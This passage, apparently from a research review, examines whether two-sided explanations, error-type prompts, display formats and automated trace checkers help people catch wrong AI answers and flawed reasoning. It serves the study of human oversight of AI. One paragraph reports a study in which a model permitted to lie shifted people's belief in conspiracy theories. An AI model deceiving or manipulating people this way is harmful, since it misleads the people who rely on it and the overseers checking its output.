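These are all possible mistakes, but the solution contains none of them. A reader who knows calculus can check this and dismiss the objections, while a reader who doesn't know calculus just sees reasons on both sides. The prompt will produce objections to every answer, so their presence doesn't show whether an answer is wrong. They help only if objections to wrong answers tend to identify a real mistake that readers can recognise. Palod and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

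### Fact-checking with arguments for both sides

An earlier experiment compared two-sided explanations with the sources behind them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, to mark 20 claims each as true or false. Half of the claims were false, and all came from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool readers.

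One group saw only the claim. The others also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), both the passages and the explanation, or two explanations by ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. ChatGPT had the same passages when it wrote its explanations. When it wrote a single explanation, its verdict was correct for 78% of the claims.

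| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 73% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 74% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | about 77% (calculated) |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | about 69% (calculated) |

A single explanation gave nearly the same overall accuracy as the passages and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But it made people much worse on the claims that ChatGPT had misjudged. Arguments for both sides removed this harm, raising accuracy on those claims from 35% to 56%, but they lowered accuracy on the other claims from 87% to 73%. Both changes were statistically significant. The passages did about as well as the two-sided arguments where ChatGPT was wrong, and six percentage points better where it was right.

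In both experiments, people who saw a two-sided explanation accepted fewer correct answers than people who saw a one-sided one, but more than people who saw no explanation. They also caught more wrong answers than either group, although the evidence for this from the exam problems is weak.

Part of the fall from 87% to 73% may have a simpler cause: Si and colleagues didn't show ChatGPT's verdict to people who saw both sides, so those people couldn't just follow it. Palod and colleagues showed the AI's answer to everyone, and acceptance of right answers fell only from 74.0% to 67.7%. But the tasks and models differ too much for this comparison to isolate the effect of hiding the verdict.

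For a project that already shows one-sided explanations, the gains and losses give a threshold. Switching to two-sided ones in the fact-checking experiment would have cost 14 points where the model was right and gained 21 where it was wrong. With s for the share of wrong answers, overall accuracy rises only if:

21 × s > 14 × (1 − s), which means s > 40%

The figures for the exam problems give a threshold of about 36%. Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong, which is why the dual explanation compared so well in their experiment. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 true-or-false labels wrong, the fact-checking figures suggest that two-sided explanations would save about 21 of those labels and spoil about 126 correct ones. Two-sided explanations make more sense for a batch of labels already suspected to be wrong. Bansal and colleagues tried something similar by highlighting evidence for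 both labels only on uncertain reviews, but accuracy didn't rise significantly.

### When the wrong side gives itself away

According to their comments, people who saw both explanations mostly compared how convincing the two were. In about a quarter of the comments, people had noticed that both explanations gave the same answer, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the wrong one.

Some wrong arguments also contradicted themselves. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against it that more than one spacecraft must have visited because people had proposed future missions. It then said that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted the claim, which a reader can reject without knowing any astronomy.

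Other wrong arguments contained no such clue. One false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins, when he was fifth. ChatGPT's supporting explanation repeated that he was third, and its opposing explanation ranked him fifth. Both sounded equally confident, so readers who didn't follow baseball needed a source to tell which was right.

Better models may be harder to catch when they argue for a wrong answer. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a recent language model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The model could shift average belief substantially in either direction, with no consistent advantage for the truth, though arguing against the theory produced more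 of the large changes. Later corrections could reverse the effect of arguments for a theory, so hearing the other side may protect people.

### Reasoning errors that readers overlook

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied which mistakes people notice in a model's reasoning. They showed each of 800 crowdworkers one picture with a description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about it, and a verdict that the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable. They had planted an error in most of the reasoning traces, and they asked each worker directly whether the trace contained an error.

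| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| A necessary step missing | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

Missing steps are hard to notice because readers have no text to point to. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state. Yet missing steps were the most common flaw GPT-5.2 found when it screened unaltered reasoning from six models. A trace that leaves out the hint that decided the answer is incomplete in a similar way, so readers probably miss that omission too.

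Missing steps were also the hardest errors for models to detect, but the wording of the question made a large difference. One model found 31% of them when asked generally about errors and 79% when given a list of error types, with no increase in false alarms. When asked specifically about missing steps, it found 90%, but also reported errors in half of the sound reasoning. A labelling interface could ask annotators whether the reasoning skips a step, though Park and colleagues didn't test this on people.

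Confident wording also made participants less likely to report an error. When the reasoning used expressions like "definitely" and "without doubt", 40.5% of participants reported one, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for cautious wording. These percentages only fit the table above if they include cases where the reasoning was sound, so some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms.

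Finding a flaw in the reasoning is also different from finding a wrong label. The researchers paired each piece of reasoning with both a right and a wrong verdict, so participants could not tell from a flaw whether the verdict was right. Participants who reported a planted flaw still agreed less with the verdict than those who missed it (3.3 compared with 4.1 on a seven-point scale). They may have rejected the verdict because of the flaw, or searched harder for a flaw because they already disagreed.

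### Ways of displaying the reasoning

If people miss errors because the text is hard to follow, a clearer layout might help. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for presenting a model's reasoning, with 50 participants recruited through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 wrote solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems in each format, and the researchers planted one error in some of the solutions.

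| Format | Located the planted error | Reported an error in sound reasoning | Preferred this format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A general template, then the solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

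Plain text did best on both measures, although slightly more people preferred the format with a plan. Participants most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for critical evaluation, yet it produced the most false alarms. But each person judged each format only once in this task, so each false-alarm rate comes from roughly 25 answers, and the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% is only about three answers. The difference in locating errors between plain text and the format with a plan is much larger.

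The design of Lim and colleagues' experiment may explain why the 95.5% differs so much from Park and colleagues' results, in which people missed about a third of even the easier errors. Lim and colleagues planted wrong calculations and false premises but left no steps out, and their solutions averaged only about four steps. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so they could find a mistake by comparing versions, whereas an annotator normally gets one trace. All the original solutions had reached the right answer, so the experiment measured how well people find a faulty step, not whether they accept a wrong label.

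People can miss an error even when the reasoning they are shown contradicts the conclusion. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 professionals GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. In seven of the answers, the researchers had changed only the conclusion, so that it no longer matched the reasoning. Participants rejected an estimated 25% of these answers when the text was short, 54% when it was of medium length and 31% when it was long. Only seven altered answers were divided among the three lengths, so the higher rate at medium length could be due to the particular questions. But at every length, participants accepted many of the altered answers.

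Real traces are also much longer than any of these texts. The longest text in the exam-problem study's example ran to several paragraphs for one integral, while the typical trace in Young's tests ranged from about 800 to 3,800 tokens, depending on the model. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (*When the Chain Breaks*, 2026) asked nine experienced users to examine a trace with errors. Many found it too long and repetitive, and several couldn't work out which earlier statements a conclusion depended on.

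Diagrams can make long traces easier to follow. Participants in *ReTrace* (2025) estimated how much of a trace the model had spent checking its own work. Their typical error was 14.6 percentage points with the raw text and 0.3 points with diagrams. They also summarized the model's strategy better with the diagrams. These results concern comprehension, not whether people caught wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues built a tool that automatically searches reasoning traces for errors. It splits a trace into steps, compares factual claims with web search results, and translates the logic into a form that a solver can check. It flags a claim when the search results conflict or there are none, so some flags will be false alarms that a person must dismiss. In interviews, 16 participants found the tool helpful for locating faulty steps. A labelling project could also use such flags to choose which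 labels to review.
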